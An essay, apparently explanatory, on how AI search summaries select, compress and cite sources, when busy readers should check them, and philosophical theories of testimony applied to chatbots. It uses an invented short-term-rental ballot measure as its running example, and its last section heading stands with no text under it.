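# What AI summarizers owe busy readers who cannot check their claims

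## What does relying on an AI summary involve?

An AI summarizer is any AI system that condenses sources into a short text for a reader. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do this when they search the web before answering, some phones summarize groups of news alerts, and Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. The main attraction is saving time. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, describes AI Overviews as a quicker way to get the gist of a complicated topic, with links for anyone who wants more. More than 2 billion people see them, according to a company figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Chatbots have a smaller news audience. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier.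 Of those users, 34% had asked for summaries and 39% gave speed as a reason for using chatbots for news.

Readers rely on a summary when they believe its claims, and perhaps act on them, without opening the articles it summarizes. They will soon discover a mistake about a restaurant's opening hours, but a voter who believes a false claim about a ballot measure will probably never find out.

### The rental-cap case

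Take an invented example. A city is about to vote on a measure that would cap short-term rentals, the kind of stay that people book through sites like Airbnb. One voter has three minutes to understand it and asks an AI summarizer, which finds ten articles:

- five newspapers' reprints of one wire report, about a study that found rents 2% higher where short-term rentals are common (95% interval 0% to 4%)
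- two reports of a landlord group's study, which found no effect on rents
- one independent review of the research, with mixed results
- one article from a partisan site made to look like a local newspaper
- one opinion column

A wire report is a story that a news agency supplies to many papers, which often print it nearly word for word. The interval is the study's margin of uncertainty. The best estimate is 2%, but the data also fit an effect of zero or 4%. So the ten articles amount to two studies, a review, and two pieces written to persuade. Anyone who compared the articles would notice fairly soon that five share the same paragraphs.

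That much copying is plausible. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out the matches for many copies. Of the 12,243 groups of copies, 4,693 spanned three or more outlets.

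### From ten articles to two sentences

The summarizer starts by searching, though not with the voter's own words. Google says its AI features use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches web pages and then writes its answer from them. They also use query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several searches. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds also produces searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The second search rests on an assumption that the person wants to avoid chemicals.

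Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied this stage by replaying 651 questions about home internet service through the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT split each question into about four searches, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. In 28% of its searches, it included a brand that the user had not mentioned. When the researchers asked the same question twice on one day, the two sets of searches overlapped by less than 3% and the cited pages by 15%. They tested a small model on commercial questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to ballot measures or to the ChatGPT app. But the voter sees neither the searches nor the articles that a different wording would have turned up. Even on Google, scrolling down to the ordinary results only partly solves this problem. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews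 did not appear on the first page of those results.

The system then chooses passages, much more often from pages near the top of its search results. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Some of that difference comes from position alone. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's underlying model the same eight sources in different orders, and it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. In the rental case, if a wire reprint is listed first and the independent review eighth, the review may contribute nothing, and the voter has no way of knowing that it was there.

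Then the system compresses the text by merging passages that agree and dropping most of the rest. This easily hides how many separate investigations are behind a claim, so five reprints can look like five confirmations. To test for this, Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. When they replaced one report with three identical reprints, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from 2025, the share rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and it fell to zero once a note explained that all the copies came from one wire story. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repeating a piece of information was enough to overturn models' preference for more credible sources, even when no new source had been added. Judging a claim is a different task from summarizing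 it, so these results show a risk but don't measure how often summaries make this mistake. But a model can discount copies only if it can tell that they are copies, and the voter can't tell from the compressed summary.

A language model writes a summary piece by piece, choosing likely continuations based on the pages it is given and what it absorbed in training. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) pointed out that training a summarizer to produce likely text does not necessarily reward it for sticking to the source. Giving models web search has not removed the influence of their training. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. A reader cannot tell from the finished paragraph which words came from an article and which came from the model's training.

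Last, the system attaches links. These help, but a link shows only that a page exists. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that a page may not support the sentence it is linked to, and that the choice of sources, the writing and the display of citations are often hidden inside the platform. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims in AI Overviews from March and April 2026, which a reader of the summary alone could not have detected.

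Suppose the voter reads this summary: "Multiple reports show that short-term rentals raise rents by 2%. Landlords dispute this." It links to three of the wire reprints and one article about the landlords' study.

### True, faithful, complete

A summary can be judged by two standards. It is true if it describes the world correctly, and faithful if it agrees with its sources. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example that fails both standards, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary states that the regulator rejected it. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summarization errors, includes a case where the passage states that water has a smell and the summary states that water is odorless.

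*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that more than half of the names and other entities that summarizers of the time included without finding them in the source were correct.

The reverse case matters more to the voter. Suppose the wire report had misprinted the study's 2% as 12%, and all five papers had copied the error. A summary that gave 12% would match every linked article but still be wrong about the study, and reading those articles would only make the voter more confident in the wrong figure.

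When sources disagree, a claim can be faithful to one and not another. "Short-term rentals have no effect on rents" is faithful to the landlord group's study but not to the other one. A summarizer can avoid this problem by attributing each finding to its source. "One study found rents 2% higher" is true whatever effect short-term rentals actually have, whereas "short-term rentals raise rents by 2%" presents the study's estimate as a fact about the city.

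Neither standard detects omissions. Nearly every word of the voter's two sentences has some support. There are multiple reports, they do give a figure of 2%, and landlords do dispute it. But the summary leaves out that the reports rely on the same study, that the study's range reaches zero, that the landlords have a study of their own, and that an independent review found mixed results. A voter who knew all that might well vote differently. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs described how human persuaders can influence people through a biased selection of facts, even without stating a falsehood. A summarizer can have the same effect without any motive.

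Omissions are hard to catch because a missing fact leaves nothing in the text to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026). Their paper, *COVERAGE-TRACE*, describes a method that replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative ("three quarters of schools" becomes "two thirds") and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact and change little if it omits it. Given one summary of each kind, the method gave the omitting one the higher omission score 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that looked only at the text and 50% for chance. After a correction for changes of wording, the method's figure fell to about 60%. These results were obtained with access to the source and with the fact to check already chosen.

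*OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in AI summaries of hospital records, splits the task into two judgments: whether a piece of information belongs in the summary, and whether it is there. It can learn to make the first judgment from summaries that clinicians wrote. Nobody has a comparable set of agreed summaries for a disputed ballot measure, where supporters and opponents would disagree about what belongs.

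### When checking is worth the time

The voter could, of course, open the articles. Whether that makes sense depends on more than how busy the voter is. A time-poor reader is a reader for whom checking a claim costs more than the checking is likely to be worth, and a simple rule makes this precise. Check only if

e × d × L > c

Here e is the chance that the summary contains an error that matters (including a serious omission), d is the chance that checking would catch it, L is the loss if the error stands, and c is the time or effort checking takes. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes. Suppose e is 0.09, d is 0.5, checking takes 10 minutes, and the voter would give up an hour to avoid being misled, so L is 60. The expected gain from checking is 0.09 × 0.5 × 60 = 2.7 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes it takes, so the voter does better not to check. With the other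 numbers fixed, checking is worthwhile only when e is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 60), or one third.

The other terms matter as much as the error rate. If an on-screen feature let the voter check equally well in two minutes, the threshold would drop from 33% to about 7%, and checking would be worthwhile. If the most likely fault is an omission, d may be far lower than 0.5, since opening one more wire reprint will not reveal the review that the summary left out. At a d of 0.1, a ten-minute check would not be worthwhile even if the summary were certain to contain an error.

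One fair objection is that readers don't have to choose between checking for ten minutes and not checking at all. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a matter of degree, where a little effort catches the obvious errors and deeper checks take more and more effort. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out a version for office work in which the checker chooses how long to look. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above κ ÷ (C − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, C is the time lost by missing it and R is the time needed to repair it. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%, so an analyst with a lot at stake should check nearly everything. With the voter's numbers, the threshold is 24% (a fifty-fifty chance of success in ten minutes implies a κ of about 14 minutes, and repair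 takes no time). A quick look is a better use of the voter's time than a long one, but at a 9% error rate it still isn't worthwhile.

The ideas behind the rule are decades older than AI summarizers. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) excerpts at length, Herbert Simon argued that information consumes its recipients' attention, so they bear most of the burden. He held that a system reduces this burden only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A two-sentence summary of ten articles easily meets that condition, unless the reader has to go back and read the articles.

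Downs argued that a person should gather more information only while the expected return exceeds the cost, which includes time even when the information is free. One vote almost never decides an election, so knowing how to vote "correctly" brings the individual voter almost nothing. For most people, then, it is sensible to stay uninformed, which is known as rational ignorance. By that reasoning, an L of 60 minutes is too generous unless the voter likes being well informed for its own sake or hopes to influence other people, both of which Downs allowed for.

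Downs also saw that the individual calculation leaves out the benefit to others. Everyone benefits from a well-informed electorate, whether or not they did any of the reading, so each person has a reason to leave the reading to others. If 100,000 voters read the same summary, a ten-minute check by one of them is worth 2.7 minutes to that voter, but it would be worth 4,500 hours in total if the result reached all of them.

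The voter also does not know e. Lijo makes the same point about office workers, who have to estimate the error rate by checking. Guessing too low can let more errors through. In his experiment, which used an AI reviewer in place of a person, telling the reviewer that drafts were ten times more reliable than they were led it to pass a wrong figure in 22.5% of them, up from none. The voter could try to learn e from experience, but this would be slow because each check catches only half of all errors. To be 95% confident that e is below one third, the voter would need 17 checks in a row that found nothing, which would take nearly three hours at ten minutes each.

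## When is it reasonable to believe what one cannot check?

By the rule above, a voter with three minutes should not try to check the summary. The voter still has to decide whether to accept it, ignore it or treat it as a rumor, and the rule doesn't help with that choice because all three take the same time.

Philosophers discuss this choice under the heading of testimony, by which they mean any telling that passes information from one party to another, in or out of court. Almost everyone depends on testimony. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence means having to rely on someone else's grounds for a belief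 because one lacks them oneself.

### Where the right to believe comes from

In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in a speaker to ordinary inference from evidence. Thomas Reid disagreed. He thought people are born disposed to believe what others tell them, and pointed out that this disposition is strongest in small children, who have the least experience.

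Non-reductionists follow Reid in giving listeners a default right to believe what they are told, which contrary evidence can defeat. The best-known modern version is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, which Goldman (2001) quotes in *Experts*. It allows people to accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge defends the principle without appealing to experience. Graham (2018) reconstructs and doubts his argument in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*. C. A. J. Coady also defended a basic right to trust, arguing that nobody has seen enough at first hand to establish that testimony is reliable. Goldman isn't sure about that, because a child who hears the word "cat" can often see both the cat and the speaker looking at it. Children may therefore get early evidence that people mostly talk about things they are in a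 position to know.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, gives a detailed reductionist reply, calling a blanket right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Her opponents argue that people plainly gain knowledge from testimony, that a listener usually can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy, and that listeners must therefore have a right to trust without confirmation. Fricker rejects the second premise. She concedes that nobody could show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on some testimony, but argues that a listener needs only grounds for trusting this speaker about this claim.

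For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy about a claim if she is sincere and competent, where competence means that if she sincerely asserted the claim, it would be true. Listeners may take sincerity for granted as long as they stay alert for signs of lying. They may take competence for granted only on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name, what she had for breakfast or what is in front of her. On other subjects they need to know something about her abilities and circumstances. (People are poor at spotting lies, so the half of this advice that concerns sincerity may do less good than Fricker hoped.)

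Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that both camps treat speakers too much like thermometers. On their assurance view, a person who tells you something gives you her word. She invites you to rely on her, and her taking responsibility for the truth of the claim gives you the right to believe it. If it turns out false, you have a complaint against her. But people also give their word about things they know nothing about, so a listener still seems to need some reason to think the speaker competent.

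The dispute between Fricker and Burge makes little difference to the rental summary. Fricker would allow no default trust in a speaker's competence here, because the effect of short-term rentals on rents is not an everyday matter. Burge would allow it, but a voter who knows that AI summaries sometimes go wrong already has a reason for caution. Goldman notes that once two sources contradict each other, default principles are "of no help whatever", because nobody can be entitled to believe both. So on a contested issue, the listener needs evidence about the speakers, whether Fricker or Burge is right.

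That evidence can change whether it is reasonable to believe a speaker. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and color of each passing car. You would probably be right to believe the descriptions until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold.

### When deferring beats thinking for oneself

Most laypeople could not evaluate an expert's reasoning even if they had the time. Suppose an economist has good reasons to believe that short-term rentals raise rents, and a voter has good reasons to believe that the economist has them. Hardwig argued that the voter's belief that rentals raise rents is then rational, even if the voter could not do or judge the research and might not understand it. Otherwise, he argued, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, because each member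 would have the evidence for a smaller share of their beliefs.

He then drew a stronger conclusion, that it can be irrational to think for oneself. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. Laypeople may raise objections, but they have to let experts decide whether those objections are any good. A voter who spent an evening on the rental study's statistics would probably still judge them less well than the independent reviewer did.

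Hardwig allowed exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Deference is also impossible when the layperson has no way to find out who the experts are. When the experts are divided, the layperson should suspend judgment or, if that won't do, admit to believing on some basis other than reason.

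The rental case has several of these problems. One study comes from a landlord group, the two studies disagree, and the summary names nobody. So Hardwig's argument doesn't justify the voter in believing that short-term rentals raise rents by 2%.

It may still justify a more modest belief. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether short-term rentals raise rents, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what the leading researchers think of it. He allows that someone who knows only the answers to the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. The economists disagree about rents, but they would presumably agree that the evidence so far is mixed. A voter can reasonably defer to them on that while suspending judgment about rents. A summarizer working from ten articles is equipped to answer this kind of secondary question.

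The voter relies on the summarizer, which relies on a newspaper, which relies on a news agency, which relies on the economists. Hardwig thought such chains could support a rational belief, provided they end with someone who has the evidence. But each link adds a chance of error. If each of the four sources were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81% of the time.

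The main objection to Hardwig comes from Goldman, who reads him as holding that a layperson's trust in the experts at the far end of that chain is always blind. Goldman objects that blind trust hardly sounds like justified trust. A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have other reasons to think that the expert's are good. Hardwig had partly anticipated this, since his formula already requires good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. But he doubted that laypeople could get far without help. They might spot an obvious quack, but if they asked other doctors about a cardiologist, they would be relying on those doctors.

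Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, disputes the assumption that experts are worth deferring to. He cites evidence that they are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. If he is right, the voter should be wary of an economist's forecast of how the cap will affect rents next year. The objection is weaker against a report of what a study measured, because such a report doesn't call for the same kind of judgment.

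### Five ways to choose between experts

Goldman answers the charge of blindness by listing five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records. He did not think laypeople would always have them. How many does the voter have after reading "Multiple reports show that short-term rentals raise rents by 2%. Landlords dispute this"?

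A layperson usually can't check the steps of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks she can still learn something from watching two experts debate. If one of them answers every point and the other leaves points unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more, although a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than she is. The voter sees only a two-sentence summary, not a debate. Goldman expected this problem for readers of the popular press, who may get only a truncated version of each side's case, and the summary truncates it much further. It also reduces the landlords' study to the word "dispute". A voter looking for signs of who has the better case would conclude that one side has findings and the other has a complaint, when that difference comes from the summarizer's wording.

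The phrase "multiple reports" makes it look as if experts agree. On Goldman's account, a second source adds weight to a claim only if it was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one, so newspapers that reprint a wire report add nothing. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this holds in general. Even so, the voter would learn more about expert agreement from the omitted review.

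Goldman also considers credentials a kind of agreement, because established experts award them to people they have judged competent. A summary can include credentials in a few words, but this one gives no one's name, employer or qualifications.

Evidence of an expert's interests is often the easiest kind for a layperson to get, and it can be telling. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The word "landlords" gives the voter some evidence of interests, but only for one side. Goldman holds that a layperson with excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of bias in the other and nothing else to go on may put more trust in the second. The voter nearly meets those conditions, but perhaps only because the summary omits who paid for the first study.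 The voter cannot tell whether it was a hotel chain, which would gain from a cap on its competitors.

Track records may be the best evidence, according to Goldman, and laypeople can sometimes judge them without becoming experts. Few people can predict when a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting it right must know something about eclipses. Similarly, people who can't fix a car can tell whether the mechanic did. Claims about rents are much harder to check this way, because if the cap passes, residents will see what happens to rents but not what would have happened without it.

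The voter does have some experience with the summarizer itself, which may have been right about opening hours and train times for months. But that track record is for a different kind of question.

So the summary gives the voter half of one kind of evidence, a misleading version of two others and nothing on the remaining two. The fault lies more with this summary than with short summaries in general. At the end of his paper, Goldman asked what "communicational intermediaries" might help laypeople replace blind trust with justified belief, and a summarizer could be one. If the first study came from a university, the summary could have read: "A study by university economists found rents 2% higher; one that landlords paid for found no effect; and an independent review found mixed results." That is 11 words longer than the original, and it gives the voter some evidence about credentials, interests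 and agreement.

### Can an AI system testify?

Even with the better summary, the voter has to rely on the summarizer for the claims that a review exists and that its results were mixed. The theories of testimony all began as theories about people. Whether any of them covers a machine's sentences depends on whether an AI system can tell someone something.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out three arguments that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless. The first is that a word refers to a thing through a chain of earlier uses, which speakers extend by deliberately repeating the word, and a chatbot repeats nothing deliberately. The second is that speech gets its meaning from what speakers intend to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. The third is that meaningful speech requires speakers who follow conventions, which they can do only if they are able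 to do otherwise. Mallory cites Bernard Williams, who held that a machine can't make assertions because it can't decide whether to say what it believes. These arguments don't depend on the details of how a chatbot works, but Mallory applies them only to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might escape them.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Trusting someone's testimony means supposing that they know what they are talking about and are sincere. Both require beliefs, which chatbots don't have in the usual sense. Magnus accepts that this depends on what beliefs are, and doesn't try to settle that question. Someone who thinks a belief is just a stable internal state that guides what a system does will find the argument much less convincing.

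If an AI system can't assert anything, the assurance view gives the reader no reason to believe its summary, because nobody has given their word that the review found mixed results. An editor who checks an AI-written summary and publishes it under the newspaper's name does take responsibility for it in the way that Moran and Hinchman describe. But no editor reads the answer that a chatbot composes for one voter. Even if the company behind the chatbot is legally or morally answerable for its mistakes, that is different from vouching for the answer beforehand.

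Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the other two theories have a different problem. Burge's default right assumes that intelligible speech indicates a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a source of truth. But chatbots produce intelligible text even when they are wrong. Reductionists ask for positive reasons, but the reasons people commonly rely on include a speaker's being articulate, consistent and confident, and chatbots seem to be all of these regardless of accuracy. Fricker advises watching the speaker's manner, which someone reading a chatbot's text cannot do.

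#### Make-believe and calculators

Mallory doesn't conclude that chatbot users are confused. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign that a program could easily induce delusion. Mallory thinks she knew what the program was and played along, much like a theatergoer who cries when a character dies.

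According to fictionalism, the text on the screen is a prop in a game of make-believe in which somebody is speaking. Such games can teach us about the real world. If you imagine Italy as a boot, you can learn that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the foot. A pocket calculator has no intentions either, but we learn sums from it by treating the marks on its display as answers to our questions. This works because the marks reliably match the correct results, whereas playing the same sort of game with a Ouija board teaches us nothing about the dead.

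Fictionalism therefore explains how people can learn from a chatbot, but not whether they should believe it. Mallory leaves that question to be settled for each system from facts about its design and data. The voter's reason to believe a chatbot must then come from its reliability, not from the feeling of being told something. Comparing it to a calculator is too generous, because anyone who has seen a calculator get a few sums right can expect it to get the next one right, and a few correct answers from a chatbot don't justify the same confidence.

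#### Chatbots as tools

Heersmink and colleagues class chatbots, along with online calendars and navigation systems, as cognitive artifacts, which are objects that help people remember, calculate, find their way or find things out. They borrow the term "surrogate expert" for a tool that can't testify but can direct people to what the real experts have said, which describes a summarizer rather well. Readers should then match their trust to how well the tool does this job, and Heersmink and colleagues suggest Goldman's list as a starting point for judging this.

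They doubted that users could apply it to the chatbots of 2023, because the companies disclosed so little about the training data and nobody could explain why a given question produced a given answer. In early March 2023, ChatGPT gave 1815 as the year Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*. By July it gave 1502, which is about right. A view of ChatGPT's reliability formed in the spring would have been out of date by the summer. When asked for a short essay with references on the extended mind (the theory that tools can form part of a person's thinking), ChatGPT cited a nonexistent journal article and Google's Bard cited a nonexistent book. The authors' names resembled those of real scholars in the field, so the citations would have looked like ordinary scholarship to a novice, though a specialist would have noticed the problem.

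Those products answered largely from their training, and ChatGPT could not search the web at all. A current summarizer that links to the pages it used removes part of the problem. Heersmink and colleagues recommended such links, along with some indication of how confident the system is in an answer. The remaining problem is what they call, after the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, an "epistemic responsibility gap". With most instruments, some expert understands them well enough to assure everyone else that they work. A specialist can tell you whether a particular answer from a language model is right, but no one can vouch for its answers in general.

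The gap is smaller for a reader who only wants to know how often a product gets a certain kind of question right. Testers can measure that without being able to explain any single answer, much as doctors could show that a drug worked before they knew how. The reader would then rely on the testers, which adds a link to Hardwig's chain.

#### Why the usual ways of sorting sources fail

Magnus describes five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they find online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023.

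Most people would first ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks that a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk and no separate model of the world they talk about. He considers a counterexample, in which researchers trained a language model on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus answers that this model had seen only Othello games, whereas a chatbot's representation of any board would be one small part of a model of everything that people say. His argument seems insufficient, because Goldman's eclipse test doesn't require anyone to know how the astronomer predicts eclipses. If a system kept giving answers that laypeople could later confirm, they would have a reason to treat it as an authority on questions of that kind, however it worked internally. A summarizer can also rely on the authority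 of the pages it draws on, as long as it reports them accurately.

His point about style is stronger. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up the vocabulary while learning the subject. Chatbots learned the vocabulary from text, so sounding like an expert is no sign that they have expert knowledge. Judging whether the content is plausible helps only to rule out absurd claims. When Magnus asked about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone could see was wrong from the name alone. The voter can't catch a wrong figure this way, because a 12% effect on rents sounds as plausible as a 2% effect.

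People also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This makes sense with a human source, because it would be a coincidence if she knew only what they already knew. ChatGPT, however, could give a pretty good account of a well-known argument and then get the closely related thesis flatly wrong. The voter might know the date of the vote and the wording of the measure, and find that the summarizer has both right, but this is little evidence that it has read the studies correctly.

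The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who is going to consult traditional sources anyway may not need the chatbot. The second point is wrong for busy readers, because a summarizer is useful to them only if it compares the sources for them. But they can't see how well it has done so.

Magnus concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason that they could explain, and that familiar habits don't supply one. A good record on similar questions would, though Magnus doubts that anyone can state it as a single figure, because the systems keep changing and their answers vary with topic and wording. He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots are never worth believing, and he allows that people might combine the familiar methods or find others.

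#### Treating AI systems as if they were witnesses

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, accepts that current chatbots probably lack the intentions that testimony requires. It recommends treating them as if they were human testifiers when reasoning about when to rely on them, rather than inventing new concepts for them. Scientists use analogies in much the same way, knowing that the model differs from the thing itself.

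In the rental case, the voter might imagine an assistant who skimmed ten articles in a few seconds and came back with two sentences. Most people would know to ask whether this assistant had done well on similar jobs, whether he noticed that five of the articles were the same, and who the "multiple reports" were. The analogy is useful because it prompts ordinary caution that a polished screen may not. It also misleads in places. A person who can summarize a book competently will rarely cite another book that doesn't exist, but the chatbots that Heersmink and colleagues tested did both. A human assistant also has a reputation to lose. So the analogy suggests good questions, but the voter needs evidence about the actual system to answer them and to be justified in believing the summary.

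Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, goes further and challenges the assumption that a testifier must be human or even alive, which he regards as an intuitive bias rather than a requirement of testimony. If he is right, theories of testimony could in principle apply directly to AI systems. That would help the voter less than it seems, because a machine that counts as a testifier still has to be competent, and Fricker gives even human strangers no default credit for competence on a subject like this one. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, another thesis, concludes by contrast that a language model can in limited circumstances be a credible expert but can't be a credible testifier of the standard kind.

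These positions disagree about what the summarizer is doing, but they require much the same of the reader. Except perhaps for Burge's default, none of them entitles the voter to believe a summary of a contested issue just because it is clear and well written. The voter needs a reason to think the product handles this sort of question well. That reason need not come from personal checking, and for most readers it could only come from tests published by others.

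### Knowing that and understanding why

If the voter has such a reason and the summary is accurate, does the voter know what the studies found or merely have a reasonable opinion? Hardwig raised this question with an example in which an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He can confirm that the physicist's credentials are excellent, but he has no idea what a quark is. It seems odd to say that he knows something he doesn't understand.

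Denying that people can know what they cannot check may be odder than accepting it. Hardwig described an experiment on short-lived particles, reported in a paper with 99 authors, who had gone through 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. No one person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argued that unless we say nobody knows the result, either people can know things without having the evidence or fully understanding them, or the group knows and its members individually do not. If the first is true, a voter with a reliable summary can know what the studies found.

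Understanding why something is true is harder to pass on. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that accepting dependence uncritically can open a gap between knowledge and understanding. Alison Hills describes understanding as the abilities to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words and work out what would be different if the reasons were different. Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can pass on understanding by testimony, and that a good teacher can at most set up the conditions in which a student comes to understand.

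If the summary had added that owners who rent to tourists take homes off the long-term market, leaving fewer for tenants, the voter could repeat a reason. One way to test whether the voter also understands it, in Hills's sense, is to ask about a city with thousands of empty apartments, or one where most tourist rentals are spare rooms that the owners would never let to a tenant. A voter who has grasped the point about supply, rather than only memorized the sentence, can see that the cap's effect should be smaller in both cases.

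So an extra sentence can supply the materials for understanding, and some readers will do the rest themselves. It matters little for this purpose whether the summarizer understands anything, since textbooks don't understand their subjects either. (*The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* denies that such systems understand, except as a metaphor.) Unlike with a textbook or a notification, the voter can ask a chatbot about the spare rooms. That makes it a little more like Zagzebski's teacher, but asking takes time that this reader lacks.

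The extra sentence could also mislead the voter. Fewer homes for tenants would explain why rents were higher where short-term rentals were common, but so would tourists and well-paid tenants liking the same neighborhoods. If the study behind the 2% figure didn't test which explanation was right, a summary that gives one of them goes beyond its source. The voter would find the claim more convincing and feel they understood it, but would have a less accurate idea of the evidence.

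For some purposes, knowing is enough. Someone who wants to know whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol can defer to the pharmacist. But a vote on a rental cap also depends on how much weight to give to tenants' rents, owners' incomes and a city's character. Hills developed her account with moral questions in mind, and argued that a person who merely takes someone else's word on what is right is missing something important, even if the advice is good. The voter can leave the estimate of 2% to the economists, but deciding whether 2% is worth restricting what people do with their homes requires some grasp of who gains, who loses and why.

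## How do people use AI summaries of news, and do they check them?

The voter with three minutes is hypothetical, but surveys and browsing records show how real readers use AI summaries, and a few experiments have tested what people do when an AI system gives them a wrong answer. People who go to chatbots for news tend to follow the news more closely than average, which one might not expect.

### Who asks a chatbot for news

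The broadest figures come from the Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute's yearly survey. The 2026 survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based. Each week, 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, ranging from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

The Reuters Institute found weekly use of 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. Use was also higher at the political extremes (16% on the far left, 15% on the far right), where people tend to be more interested in news. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the report, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that this is because readers have to open a chatbot and type something to get news from it.

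About a third of these users had asked for a summary. The most common use overall was asking follow-up questions (42%), while 35% had asked for the latest news and 33% had asked the chatbot to judge whether a source was reliable. In Canada and the UK, though, summaries were the most common use. Wanting more depth or explanation (42%) was a slightly more common motive than speed. Someone who reads a summary and then asks three questions about it is spending time that the rental voter doesn't have.

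Busy readers probably see most of their AI summaries at the top of a search page, without asking for them. The figures above leave those readers out because the survey covered standalone chatbots but not the AI answers in search engines, as the host of the Reuters Institute's podcast points out. Google turns AI Overviews off for some queries about breaking news but leaves them on for more general questions related to the news, such as how short-term rentals affect rents.

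Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People may use chatbots because they already trust them, or come to trust them through use, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Even if trust grows with use, it may not be well founded, because a reader who rarely checks a chatbot's summaries will have a pleasant experience whether or not they are accurate.

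### The 4% who click

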